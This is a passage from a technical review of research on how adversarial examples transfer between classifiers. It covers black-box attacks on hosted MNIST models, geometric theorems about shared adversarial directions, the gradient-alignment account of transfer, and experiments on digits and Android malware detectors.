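The tree's fragility may explain both results. Each new image in the substitute's training set differs from an existing one by 0.1 at nearly every pixel, and these changes can accumulate over the rounds. If they often push pixels across the tree's thresholds, the tree will label many of the new images erratically, and the substitute will learn from those labels. The results with the periodic step fit this explanation, since it improved both kinds of substitute for every other target but made both worse for the tree.

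The noise test missing from the grid would help check this explanation. Papernot and colleagues also don't report how often the tree mislabelled examples made on its own substitutes, so their results don't show whether a closer match would make the attack on the tree more effective.

### The attacks on Amazon and Google

Papernot and colleagues next attacked models hosted by two commercial services, Amazon Machine Learning and the Google Cloud Prediction API. Both automatically trained a classifier on data that a customer uploaded.

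Google shut down the Prediction API on 30 April 2018. According to the AWS page *What is Amazon Machine Learning?*, Amazon no longer updates its service or accepts new users for it, and recommends the newer SageMaker AI. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the security of current hosted models, but they are still useful as measurements of transfer to two models trained by other people's software.

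The researchers uploaded the MNIST training images to both services. Both resulting models labelled about 92% of the test digits correctly. They then trained substitutes from 100 test images, using only the labels that the services returned. Finally, they made 10,000 FGSM examples on each substitute with ε = 0.3. The hosted models mislabelled the following percentages:

| Substitute | Queries | Amazon | Google |
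|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 800 | 96.19 | 88.94 |
| Network | 800 | 87.44 | 84.50 |
| Logistic regression | 6,400 | 96.43 | 92.05 |
| Network | 6,400 | 96.78 | 97.17 |
| Logistic regression, both refinements | 2,000 | 95.83 | 97.72 |
| Network, both refinements | 2,000 | 95.68 | 91.57 |

With 800 queries, logistic regression was the better substitute for both services. With 6,400, the network matched logistic regression on Amazon and did better on Google. The extra queries barely helped logistic regression on Amazon, perhaps because it has fewer parameters to learn and was already close to its best performance.

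The 96.19% rate against Amazon measures transfer from one logistic regression model to another rather than between methods. After the attack, Papernot and colleagues found in Amazon's documentation that the service used multinomial logistic regression, the version for more than two classes. AWS confirms this for all of the service's multi-class models. The rate is close to the rates above 94% that the researchers had found between their own logistic regression models. The rates for the network substitute, 87.44% after 800 queries and 96.78% after 6,400, do measure transfer between methods.

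Amazon's service, however, could divide a numeric input into ranges, or bins, and learn a separate weight for each. AWS describes how it suggested a number of bins from the data, and an example on Safari Books Online shows an automatically generated recipe that bins every numeric input. The researchers kept the default settings, so Amazon may have binned their pixels too. The model's score would then have been a sum of step functions of the pixels, and the two logistic regression models would have differed more than their shared name suggests.

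Google never disclosed its method, as far as Papernot and colleagues know. They suspect that it was also a shallow model, one without the many layers of a deep network. The substitute network's 84.50% and 97.17% would then measure transfer between methods, whereas the logistic regression figures would do so if Google used a deep network.

The two models misclassify only about 8% of clean inputs, which is too few to explain these rates. The researchers did not test random changes of the same size. This omission matters more for Google because its model may not have been linear.

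The MetaMind experiment gives another reason for this test. As ε increased, the network came to label most of the altered images as 4 or 8. At ε = 0.25, it labeled 89% of the 3s as 8. An attack that exploits the boundaries around each digit could produce this pattern, but so could a large change that the network classifies as a 4 or an 8 regardless of the original digit. Testing random changes with the same ε would help distinguish the two explanations.

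### Retraining on adversarial examples

Papernot and colleagues also tested a defence on Google's service. They added their adversarial examples to the training data and had the service train a new model, which labelled 91.25% of clean test digits correctly. Then they trained a new network substitute to imitate this model. The new model mislabelled 94.2% of the examples from this substitute after three rounds and 100% after six. The corresponding rates for the original model were 84.50% and 97.17%, so retraining gave no protection.

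Šrndić and Laskov had found a similar problem when they retrained a copy of PDFrate's random forest. Adding altered malicious files to the training data protected the forest if the attacker altered files in the same way, but its detection accuracy fell below 10% against a different attack.

Adversarial training in the usual sense doesn't rely on a fixed collection of old examples. It makes new ones on the current model throughout training. Google's service did not allow this, so Papernot, Jha and colleagues tried it on a network of their own, with FGSM examples made after every batch of training images. They then attacked the network directly and through a substitute:

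| ε in training | ε in the attack | Error on examples made on the target | Error on examples made on the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

Adversarial training with ε = 0.15 made the network look safer than it was. Examples made on the substitute fooled the network more often than examples made on the network itself, which is typical of gradient masking. Training with ε = 0.3 almost completely stopped examples made with the same ε from transferring.

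The difference from Google's result could come from the fresh examples, the deep network, or both. A linear model is less able to adapt because it uses the same weights for every image, so it can't become less sensitive only around the training digits. The 1.31% also applies only to FGSM, and an attack with many smaller steps might have succeeded more often.

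## Which direction transfers between linear classifiers and ReLU networks

In the 2016 grid, the network was the hardest target to fool. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) gives a geometric account of a similar asymmetry. It proves that certain changes to an input must fool whole families of classifiers at once. The paper's directions for a class of simple networks also fool linear classifiers, but its directions for linear classifiers can fail on the networks.

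### Adversarial directions

Suppose a classifier h correctly labels an input x as y. A direction v is adversarial for h at x if h(x + c·v) differs from y for some positive number c. There is no limit on c, so the change to x may far exceed any normal perturbation budget.

A linear classifier with two classes, +1 and −1, labels x by the sign of its score w · x + b. Equal steps in a given direction change this score by equal amounts. For a point labelled +1, half of all directions lower the score and will eventually change the label, so it is unsurprising that two linear classifiers share some adversarial directions. A single direction that works for every linear classifier that fits the data would be more interesting.

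The best direction for attacking one classifier need not transfer to another. For example, two linear classifiers with zero bias and weights (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1) both correctly classify the training points (0, 1), labeled +1, and (0, −1), labeled −1. Moving almost straight left from (0, 1) lowers the first classifier's score fastest, but it raises the second classifier's score, so the change never transfers.

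### The maximum-margin direction

A classifier's margin is the distance from its boundary to the closest training point. A hard-margin SVM is the linear classifier with the largest margin among those that label every training point correctly. Its weight vector, w*, is perpendicular to its boundary. Charles and colleagues prove that, for every linear classifier that separates the same data, the direction −w* is adversarial at every training point labelled +1 and w* is adversarial at every training point labelled −1.

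The proof relies on a standard fact about SVMs. The vector w* equals Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ and yᵢ are the training points and their labels, no αᵢ is negative, and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. For any other separating classifier, with weights w and constant b,

w · w* = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w · xᵢ) = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w · xᵢ + b).

Adding b to each w · xᵢ doesn't change w · w* because the αᵢyᵢ sum to zero. The classifier labels each xᵢ correctly, so each yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) is positive, and w · w* is therefore positive too. Moving against w* then lowers the score steadily until the label changes. In the two-point example, w* points straight up, and moving (0, 1) down by slightly more than 1 changes its label under both classifiers.

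The required distance depends on the classifier. If its margin is γ and the largest possible margin is γ*, a point at distance D from its boundary needs a step of at most about D·γ*/γ. For the closest training point, D equals γ, so a step just over γ* is enough. The theorem from Charles and colleagues supports a single step size for all separating classifiers only at this closest point, although they also say that one size works for every training point. If the example had a third training point at (5, 1), labelled +1, the classifier with weights (1, 0.1) would still separate the data, but changing its prediction for that point would take a downward move of 51. With weights (1, 0.01), it would take 501.

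A second theorem covers two linear classifiers trained on separate samples of n points from the same source. It assumes that no input is longer than R, no weight vector is longer than B, and each classifier labels at least a share 1 − ρ of its own training points correctly with a score of at least 1 in size. With probability at least 1 − 4/n², some direction is then adversarial for both classifiers on at least

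(1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

points from each sample. The proof first shows that each classifier probably labels most of the other's training points correctly. It then applies the first theorem to the points that both get right. With n = 10,000, ρ = 0.05 and BR = 10, the formula guarantees 5,786 points per sample. With BR = 39, it guarantees none.

The shared direction comes from points that both classifiers label correctly, so finding it this way requires access to both. An attacker with access only to the source model would normally follow that model's weights. The theorem therefore proves that a shared weakness exists, but not that an ordinary attack will find it. For SVMs, an ordinary attack may come close to the shared direction, because SVM training already favours a wide margin.

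The results extend to linear classifiers with more than two classes if we compare two classes at a time. For example, moving an image classified as a 3 along the maximum-margin direction from 3s to 8s eventually raises the score for 8 above the score for 3. The classifier can then no longer label the image a 3, though it may label it as some digit other than 8.

### Networks with a convex region

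A two-layer ReLU network computes

f(x) = Σ vᵢ · max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ).

Each term is one hidden unit, which outputs zero unless its weighted sum is positive. Charles and colleagues consider networks in which no output weight vᵢ is negative. The label is +1 if f(x) exceeds a fixed threshold and −1 otherwise.

In such a network, the region labelled −1 is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Each hidden unit's output is flat and then rises, so it is a convex function, and a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is also convex. The inputs on which a convex function stays below a threshold form a convex region.

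Let v be the direction from a training point labelled −1 to one labelled +1. A convex region is an intersection of half-spaces, each the set of points on one side of a flat boundary. The +1 point lies outside the region, so it is outside at least one of these half-spaces, while the −1 point is inside all of them. Moving along v from anywhere in the region therefore leads towards that half-space's boundary, so any point that the network labels −1 must eventually leave the region and become +1. The published proof includes the claim that v leads out of every half-space, which is not true in general, but leaving one half-space is enough to leave the region.

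The same v works for every network in the family that labels the two chosen points correctly, whatever its width and weights. It also works for every linear classifier that labels them correctly, because a linear classifier's regions are half-spaces, which are convex. The maximum-margin direction is not guaranteed to work on the networks, because the proof for that direction relies on a score that changes at a constant rate.

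### An example in two dimensions

The paper's appendix gives a data set and a network meant to show this failure, but the printed network assigns the same label to all three training points. A simpler network on the same points does show the failure. The points are (−1, 1) and (1, 1), labelled +1, and (0, −1), labelled −1.

The maximum-margin classifier labels a point by the sign of its second coordinate, so w* = (0, 1). The network has two hidden units, max(0, x₁) and max(0, −x₁), both with output weight 1. Their sum is |x₁|, and the network gives the label +1 if this is at least 0.5. Both classifiers label all three points correctly. Starting from (0, −1), these are the distances at which the label changes:

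| Direction | Linear classifier | Network |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), the maximum-margin direction | 1 | never |
| (1, 2), from (0, −1) to (1, 1) | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| (1, 0), a shortest route out of the network's region | never | 0.5 |

The first two rows show the asymmetry in the theorems. Moving up never changes |x₁|, so the linear direction fails on the network, while the direction between the two training points works on both models. As the last row shows, however, an attack on the network would move sideways because that route is short, and this change never fools the linear classifier. In this example, neither model's own best attack transfers to the other. The theorem favours networks as sources only if the attacker uses the direction between two training points, which gradient attacks are not designed to find.

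### Limits of the theorem and later results

The network theorem covers only one class, so it does not guarantee that reversing the direction will work for the other. In the example, moving along −(1, 2) should change the label of +1 points to −1. This works for (1, 1), but (−1, 1) moves further left, so |x₁| grows and the network never changes its label. The theorem also applies only to a narrow family of networks. Ordinary training produces output weights of both signs, and then neither class's region has to be convex.

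The theorem's most important limitation is that it does not bound the size of the step along v. A full step turns one training point into a real example of the other class, such as a 3 into a 7, so the theorem does not show that the label changes while the digit still looks like a 3.

Later theorems remove some of these limits by considering how networks are trained. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) study two-layer ReLU networks of any width, with output weights of either sign. Training uses gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and continues after the network labels all its training data correctly. The training points have length √d, where d is the number of input coordinates, and are nearly perpendicular to one another.

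Under these conditions, subtracting a suitable multiple of the single direction Σ yᵢxᵢ from points labelled +1, and adding it to points labelled −1, changes the network's label for every training point. With m training points and a fixed share in each class, the change needs a length of at most a constant times √(d/m), which is much less than √d when m is large. The direction depends only on the training data, so it works on every network that gradient flow could reach. The proof assumes fewer training points than input coordinates, but in experiments Vardi and colleagues found that the same small change also worked on almost all points in much larger data sets.

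*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to new inputs. The data come from k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres of length √d. The adversarial direction is the sum of the centres, each multiplied by its label. If each class has a fixed share of the clusters, the required perturbation has length at most a constant times √(d/k). The same sum is the weight vector of a simple linear classifier that labels nearly all the data correctly, so the linear classifier's direction transfers to every network that gradient flow could reach.

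The change can be small because it moves the input slightly along all k centres at once. Suppose there are 25 exactly perpendicular centres of length 100 in 10,000 dimensions, so that any two are about 141 apart. The linear classifier's boundary is only 20 from each centre, while the halfway point between two centres is about 71 away. A network could avoid this weakness by using a separate hidden unit for each cluster, but Frei and colleagues prove that gradient flow does not find this solution when there are many clusters.

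These results are the best theoretical reason to expect transfer from linear classifiers to networks. They don't contradict the |x₁| example, which uses a network chosen by hand and training points that are far from perpendicular. Whether a linear direction transfers depends on what the network learns in training, and the theorems cover only two-layer networks and data with a special structure.

### Fifty networks and fifty SVMs

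Charles and colleagues also measured transfer on MNIST. They trained 50 convolutional networks with the same architecture and 50 linear SVMs, each on 10,000 images drawn at random from the 60,000 available. Any two of these samples would share only about 1,700 images on average.

For each model, they attacked 1,000 random test images with 40 projected gradient steps of size 0.01, at L-infinity budgets from 0.01 to 0.40 in steps of 0.01. This gave 50,000 examples from networks and 50,000 from SVMs at each budget, and they added 50,000 random perturbations as a control. They measured every model's accuracy on all three sets. A model's own examples made up only 2% of the set generated from its model type, so they could have little effect on the averages.

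The results appear as curves of average accuracy against the budget:

| Target | Examples made on SVMs | Examples made on networks | Random perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVMs | Largest loss of accuracy | Smaller loss, but well beyond noise | Little effect |
| Networks | Only slightly worse than noise | Large loss of accuracy | Little effect |

The random control makes this stronger evidence than the grid because it rules out the size of the changes as the only cause of the SVMs' errors on network examples. The networks' directions must therefore partly match patterns that the SVMs use. The SVMs' examples transferred weakly to the networks, but other networks' examples often fooled them, so the networks resisted the SVMs' directions in particular rather than adversarial examples in general.

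This agrees with the theorems but does not test them. The MNIST networks had ten classes, more than two layers and unrestricted output weights, and the attack followed each source's gradient rather than a line between training points. A direct test would move digits along the maximum-margin direction and along lines between classes, and record how far each digit can move before each model's predicted label changes.

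The asymmetry may also depend on the data. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, adversarial examples transferred to a similar extent in both directions between an SVM and a small network.

### Transfer from complex models to simpler ones

Charles and colleagues end by asking whether adversarial examples generally transfer more easily from higher-capacity models to lower-capacity ones than the other way around. A model's capacity is the range of functions it can learn, which researchers often approximate by the number of layers or parameters. The conjecture combines two claims that can be tested separately: that complex models resist transferred examples, and that examples made on complex models transfer well to others.

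The first has some support. Mądry and colleagues found less transfer between networks as capacity increased, although they increased the capacity of the source and target together when comparing simple and wide networks. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that wider networks had smaller input gradients and better resistance to gradient-based attacks. They were still vulnerable to the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change to the input that causes an error, so the paper concludes that increasing capacity does not provide real robustness.

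Most of the evidence on source models goes against the conjecture. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) compared many image networks as sources and found that the best were accurate but had few parameters. Examples from deeper networks usually transferred less well, with exceptions such as attacks from ResNet-44 and ResNet-56 on the shallower ResNet-20.

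In a comparison of 18 networks, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found that examples made on VGG-16 transferred well to Inception-v2, but not vice versa. VGG-16 has many more parameters than Inception-v2 but fewer layers, so whether this result supports or contradicts the conjecture depends on whether one measures capacity by parameters or by layers.

*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) avoids part of this problem by keeping the source's architecture fixed and varying how strongly it is biased toward simple functions. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 0.03, the sources with the strongest bias produced the most effective attacks. This is close to a direct test of effective capacity, and the result is the opposite of what the conjecture predicts. However, the trend was not perfectly regular, and the test used only two related architectures.

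Networks that classify the nodes of a graph show the same pattern. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) compared versions with two, three and four layers and found that attacks transferred better from smaller models to larger ones.

*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) studied transformers trained to solve linear regression problems from examples in their prompt. The attack altered some of those examples to force a chosen prediction. It transferred well between transformers with three or six layers, but attacks made on larger transformers transferred poorly to every other size.

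Anwar and colleagues also compared transformers with ordinary least squares, the classical method for the same problem. Attacks made on least squares led some transformers to similar predictions, but when the attacks were made on transformers, the two methods' predictions differed much more. The attacks therefore transferred better from least squares to transformers than in the other direction, although they change the data a model learns from rather than the input it classifies.

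Two recent studies found that adversarial examples made on small models can fool much larger ones, but neither shows which direction of transfer is easier. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, made examples on four small image networks and tested them on eight larger ones. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the larger networks averaged 32.88% accuracy. The study did not test transfer from large networks to small ones. Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, attacked large language models that sort network traffic into harmless and malicious. Examples made on logistic regression fooled them about as often as examples made on boosted trees or a neural network, so the source's complexity made little difference.

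The conjecture does not hold as a general rule. The asymmetry on MNIST is real, but it was found with linear SVMs and small convolutional networks. In other settings, adversarial examples from more complex source models often transfer less well.

Transfer can be asymmetric even between networks of equal capacity. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and initial weights, but gave some pairs input gradients of different sizes. Transfer was much more symmetric when the two gradients were similar in size. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) points out that similar decision boundaries cannot by themselves explain asymmetric transfer, because similarity is the same in both directions.

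## Gradient size, gradient alignment and the choice of surrogate

Gradient alignment stays the same when the surrogate and target are swapped, so it cannot by itself explain why attacks transfer better in one direction than the other. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis et al., 2019) derives an approximate formula for transfer that combines alignment with the size of the target's gradient. The paper tests the formula on linear classifiers, RBF SVMs and networks, and uses random forests as additional targets.

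### The increase in the target's loss

For a small change δ to an input x, the target's loss ℓ is roughly linear:

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ · ∇ℓ(x).

The attacker does not know the target's gradient ∇ℓ and uses the source's gradient, ∇ℓ̂, instead. Within an L2 budget of ε, the change that raises the source's loss fastest is a step of length ε along its gradient:

δ = ε ∇ℓ̂ / ‖∇ℓ̂‖.

Putting this step into the linear approximation gives the increase in the target's loss:

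Δℓ ≈ ε (∇ℓ̂ · ∇ℓ) / ‖∇ℓ̂‖ = ε ‖∇ℓ‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attack follows the target's own gradient, so cos θ is 1 and the increase is ε‖∇ℓ‖. The gradient alignment, cos θ, is therefore the fraction of the white-box increase that a transferred attack achieves.

Suppose ε is 1, the target's gradient has length 0.5 and the cosine is 0.6. The transferred step raises the target's loss by 0.3, and a white-box step raises it by 0.5. A random step in 784 dimensions has a typical cosine of 1/28, or 0.036, so it would move the loss by about 0.018.

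A transferred step of length ε changes the target's score as much as a white-box step of length ε cos θ. This is exact for a linear score if no pixel reaches pure black or white.

Swapping the source and target models changes which model's gradient is the target gradient, but not the cosine between the two gradients. This could explain why transfer between networks of the same architecture was more symmetric when their gradients were similar in size.

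Under an L-infinity budget, the source's best step is ε · sign(∇ℓ̂), as in FGSM. In the earlier example, the weights of two linear models had the same sign at 57% of pixels, and the transferred step moved the target's score 0.14 times as far as a white-box step would have. The cosine between the two sets of weights is also 0.14.

A rise in loss does not always change the predicted label. In the first example, both attacks succeed if the target mislabels the input once its loss has risen by 0.25, but only the white-box attack succeeds if the loss must rise by 0.4.

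### Three quantities and where they can be compared

One of the three quantities Demontis and colleagues measure is the size of the target's gradient, ‖∇ℓ‖, which limits the damage that any source can do. It can only be compared between models trained by the same method, partly because scores have no common scale. For example, multiplying an SVM's weights and constant by 10 makes the gradient of its score ten times as long without changing any predicted label.

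Gradient alignment has no units, so it can be compared across learning methods, as long as both models have a usable gradient.

The variance of the source's loss measures how much the loss at a given input would change if the source were trained on a new sample of the same kind of data. An attack moves the input to a peak of the source's loss, and if that peak exists only because of the particular training sample, the target probably has no peak there. The variance doesn't appear in the formula. Like gradient size, it should be compared only between models that use the same learning method.

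### Telling 8s from 9s

The main experiment used only the 8s and 9s from MNIST. In each of ten repetitions, Demontis and colleagues trained the targets on 5,900 digits and the sources on 5,900 others, then attacked 1,000 test digits. They trained the sources on the true labels, without querying the targets.

The five kinds of source were linear SVMs, RBF SVMs, logistic regression, networks with two hidden layers of 50 units, and ridge classifiers, which are linear models fitted to the labels by least squares. Each kind had a weakly and a strongly regularised version. Regularisation penalises large weights or otherwise limits how closely a model can fit its training data. The targets were the same ten models, trained on their own digits, plus two random forests of 30 trees, one with unlimited depth and one with a maximum depth of 8.

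The attack took repeated gradient steps within an L2 budget, continuing after the first misclassification to maximise the source's confidence in the wrong label. Many attacks stop at the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Stopping there would have given the weakly regularised sources smaller perturbations and made the comparison unfair.

The table gives error rates in percent, with the weakly regularised version first. The transfer rate is the average error of all 12 targets on the adversarial examples. It includes the 1% to 3% of digits that the targets already mislabelled.

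| Learner | White-box error as a target, ε = 1 | Transfer rate as a source, ε = 2 | Transfer rate with 20% of the source's data, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 96 / 19 | 22 / 69 | 41 / 64 |
| Logistic regression | 89 / 60 | 31 / 51 | 51 / 57 |
| Ridge classifier | 100 / 83 | 21 / 43 | 18 / 39 |
| RBF SVM | 17 / 10 | 57 / 68 | 57 / 64 |
| Network | 31 / 21 | 56 / 66 | 55 / 58 |

Strong regularisation made every learner harder to attack and a better source of transferable adversarial examples. At ε = 1, Demontis and colleagues' test gives p < 0.01 for each learner. With ten repetitions, p can be that low only if the strongly regularised source did better in all ten. This is more evidence against the conjecture that complex models make better sources.

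Nonlinear models were usually less vulnerable than linear ones, but the strongly regularised linear SVM had an error rate of 19%, slightly lower than that of either network. These error rates, unlike gradient sizes, can be compared across learners because every attack had the same budget.

The sources also needed little data. With 1,180 training digits instead of 5,900, four of the five strongly regularised sources lost between 4 and 8 points, and the fifth, logistic regression, gained 6. The weakly regularised SVM and logistic regression did much better with less data, possibly because a smaller sample contains fewer awkward digits, so fitting them all distorts the weights less.

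At ε = 5, most sources fooled the ten models other than the forests almost every time. But a change of length 5 is large enough that some of the images may have turned into the other digit. On nonlinear models, the attack also made a second attempt, starting from a digit of the opposite class that had been moved close enough to the original image to fit the budget. The smaller budgets therefore give better evidence of a shared weakness.

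### How well different learners align

The ten models with gradients form 100 source-target pairs. Across these pairs at ε = 1, gradient alignment correlated strongly (0.91) with the ratio of the target's error under the transferred attack to its error under a white-box attack. The pairs are not independent, since each model appears in many of them.

The two linear SVMs show that transfer can be asymmetric even when alignment is symmetric. At ε = 2, the strongly regularised SVM mislabelled 11% of the examples made on the weakly regularised one, while the weakly regularised SVM mislabelled 80% of those made on the strongly regularised one. The cosine was about a third in both directions, so the transferred steps were equivalent to white-box steps of about 0.7. A white-box step of length 1 gives an error of 19% on the strongly regularised SVM and 96% on the other, so 11% and 80% are close to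 what we would expect from the formula.

These are the average cosines for four of the models, measured on unaltered test digits. Because source and target had different training data, even two models of the same kind are not perfectly aligned:

| Source | Weakly regularised SVM | Strongly regularised SVM | Strongly regularised ridge classifier | Strongly regularised network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
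| Weakly regularised SVM | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Strongly regularised SVM | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Strongly regularised ridge classifier | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Strongly regularised network | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.80 |

The strongly regularised SVM's gradients aligned almost as well with the network's as with those of another strongly regularised SVM. The gradients of two weakly regularised SVMs had a cosine similarity of just 0.14, although the two models differed only in their training digits.

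A rough calculation can separate the effect of the learning method from that of the training sample. Suppose each gradient is the sum of a stable part, which is the same for any sample of digits, and a random part, which varies with the sample. If the random parts are unrelated, the cosine between the gradients of two copies of a learner trained on different samples is the stable part's share of the squared length. That share is 14% for the weakly regularised SVM, 88% for the strongly regularised SVM and 80% for the network.

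If the stable parts of the strongly regularised SVM's and the network's gradients pointed in the same direction, the cosine between the full gradients would be √(0.88 × 0.80) = 0.84. The measured values are 0.79 and 0.81. For the weakly regularised SVM and the network, the same formula gives 0.33, against measured values of 0.32 and 0.30. By this calculation, the SVMs and the network learned nearly the same direction, and the weakly regularised SVM aligns poorly almost entirely because of its training sample. The ridge classifier's cosine with the network is only about 0.45, against a calculated 0.61, so it seems to rely partly on other patterns.

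Noise of this kind may help explain why SVMs trained on separate digits rarely fooled one another in the 2016 experiment. It may also be related to the weak transfer from SVMs to networks that Charles and colleagues measured. Here, at ε = 2, the strongly regularised SVM's examples produced error rates of 68% and 59% in the two networks, while the weakly regularised SVM's examples produced 12% in both. The comparison is rough because these networks were small and separated only two classes. Still, an SVM's regularisation can evidently determine whether its examples transfer to a network.

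### Forests, which have no gradient to align

The formula does not apply to a tree, a forest or an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, because the gradient of such a model is zero almost everywhere. The formula would predict no damage, and the cosine is undefined because it requires dividing by zero. A smoothed substitute has nonzero gradients, but their alignment describes the substitute, not the original model.

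Later studies face the same problem. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) marks a purely gradient-based attack as not applicable to random forests and boosted trees. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) attacks a forest with adversarial examples generated on a convolutional network.

The forests in the MNIST experiment were very fragile. They mislabelled 2% of clean digits, but 43% to 54% of the adversarial examples at ε = 1, depending on the source. Demontis and colleagues found one tree that labelled an image 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and 9 otherwise. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, about 7 of the 255 steps between black and white. The training algorithm picks thresholds from the pixel values in the data, so when a pixel is almost always black in one class, the threshold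 can end up just above black. An L2 attack changes nearly every pixel and is likely to cross such a threshold somewhere on each path through a tree.

This explanation suggests that the forests' errors depend little on the source's direction. The two classes are equally common, so a forest whose output no longer depended on the digit would be wrong about half the time. The forests' errors stayed between 47% and 57% even at ε = 2.

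The weakly regularised SVM's poorly aligned examples are a rough substitute for the missing test with random noise. At ε = 1, they raised the average error of the ten models with gradients from 2% to only about 5%, but raised the forests' error to 43% and 45%. Almost any change of that size may be enough to cause many errors in these forests.

At ε = 5, the direction of the perturbation began to affect the forests' error, which was 51% on examples from the weakly regularised ridge classifier but 75% and 78% on those from the strongly regularised RBF SVM. Errors well above 50% mean that the examples pushed the forests towards the wrong digit rather than just making their output random, although at this budget some digits may really have changed class.

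The forests also inflate the averages in the table of transfer rates, especially for poor sources. At ε = 1, the two linear SVMs averaged 12% and 23% with the forests included, but about 5% and 17% without them. The advantage of strong regularisation is therefore larger than the published averages suggest.

### Android malware

The second experiment used DREBIN, a collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps. Each feature records whether an app has a certain property, such as a permission or a suspicious web address. Demontis and colleagues kept 5,000 features and attacked 1,000 malicious apps by adding up to 30 features to each. They did not remove features, because doing so could stop the malware from working. They counted how many of the attacked apps each detector classified as legitimate when its threshold was set to misclassify 0.5% of legitimate apps as malicious.

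Strongly regularised models were again better sources. With 30 added features, the average evasion rate over all targets rose from 43% to 62% when linear SVM sources were strongly regularised, and from 58% to 62% for network sources. Gradient alignment predicted transfer less well than on MNIST. With five added features, its correlation with the ratio of black-box to white-box evasion was 0.69.

Gradients may also be less aligned between two learners of the same type than between two of different types. The strongly regularised SVM and ridge classifier are both linear, but their alignment was only 0.12 with the SVM as the source and 0.15 the other way. Between the SVM and the strongly regularised network, it was 0.51 and 0.76 respectively. The two directions can differ because the measure for this attack depends on which features rank highest for the source. With 30 added features, the SVM's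 examples evaded the network 90% of the time and the ridge classifier only 25% of the time, although a white-box attack on the ridge classifier always succeeded.

The forests were very fragile on MNIST but were the most resistant targets on the malware data. They missed 5% of the unaltered malware and at most 15% after an attack that added 30 features. They missed only 2% to 3% of the examples from the weakly regularised ridge classifier, so those changes made the malware slightly easier to detect.

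Demontis and colleagues point out that this attack changes few features and is therefore unlikely to affect every tree. But adding 30 features was enough to defeat the networks, so the forests must also depend less on those features or spread their decisions over more features. The type of data matters too. A feature that is either present or absent has no values just above zero, so an attacker can't cross a threshold with a tiny change.

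### Smoother sources in later work

Research on deep networks has kept the main idea but complicated the advice to choose a smooth source. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) explains transfer by the smoothness of the source model and the similarity between its gradients and the target's, and treats smoother models as less complex.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested whether more robust networks make better surrogates, as might be expected if smoothness helps both robustness and transfer. Across 68 networks trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, the correlation between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 depending on the attack, so robustness did not reliably predict transfer.

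Alignment also predicts average outcomes better than individual ones. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) examined input diversity, a technique that randomly resizes an image before each gradient calculation. For individual images, alignment at the original image was almost unrelated (0.02) to whether the technique changed the outcome, and alignment averaged over the steps of the attack was weakly related (0.22). But for all eight pairs of networks, the change in average alignment along the attack correctly indicated whether the technique would help or hurt overall.

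For targets without a gradient, the variance of the source's loss suggests that an attack can adapt too closely to one source. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026), a malware study, found that FGSM examples transferred better than PGD examples from a network to a random forest, and attributed this to PGD adapting too closely to the network.

### Kernel machines and power-grid detectors

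A kernel machine, such as an RBF SVM, scores an input by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training points. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found that these models usually lost accuracy more slowly than ordinary networks as the attack budget grew. This agrees with the low white-box errors of the RBF SVMs on MNIST, but the kernel machines differed widely from one another. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, an L-infinity attack with a budget of 40/255 reduced accuracy to 73.4% for kernel logistic regression and 16.2% for an SVM with the same type of kernel.

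Strengthening the penalty on the model's weights made little difference until it reduced clean accuracy. Regularisation may therefore do less for kernel machines than it did for the linear SVM on MNIST, where it cut the white-box error from 96% to 19%. The errors of the two RBF SVMs in that experiment differed much less, at 17% and 10%. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that their main attacks, which other researchers had tuned for networks, could overstate the robustness of kernel machines. They did not test transfer, so their results are evidence about the vulnerability of targets but not about gradient alignment.

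*Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (Islam and Shihavuddin, 2026) compares transferred and white-box attacks on models that detect cyberattacks on an electricity grid. It tests logistic regression, an RBF SVM, tree ensembles, a small neural network and two simulated quantum models.

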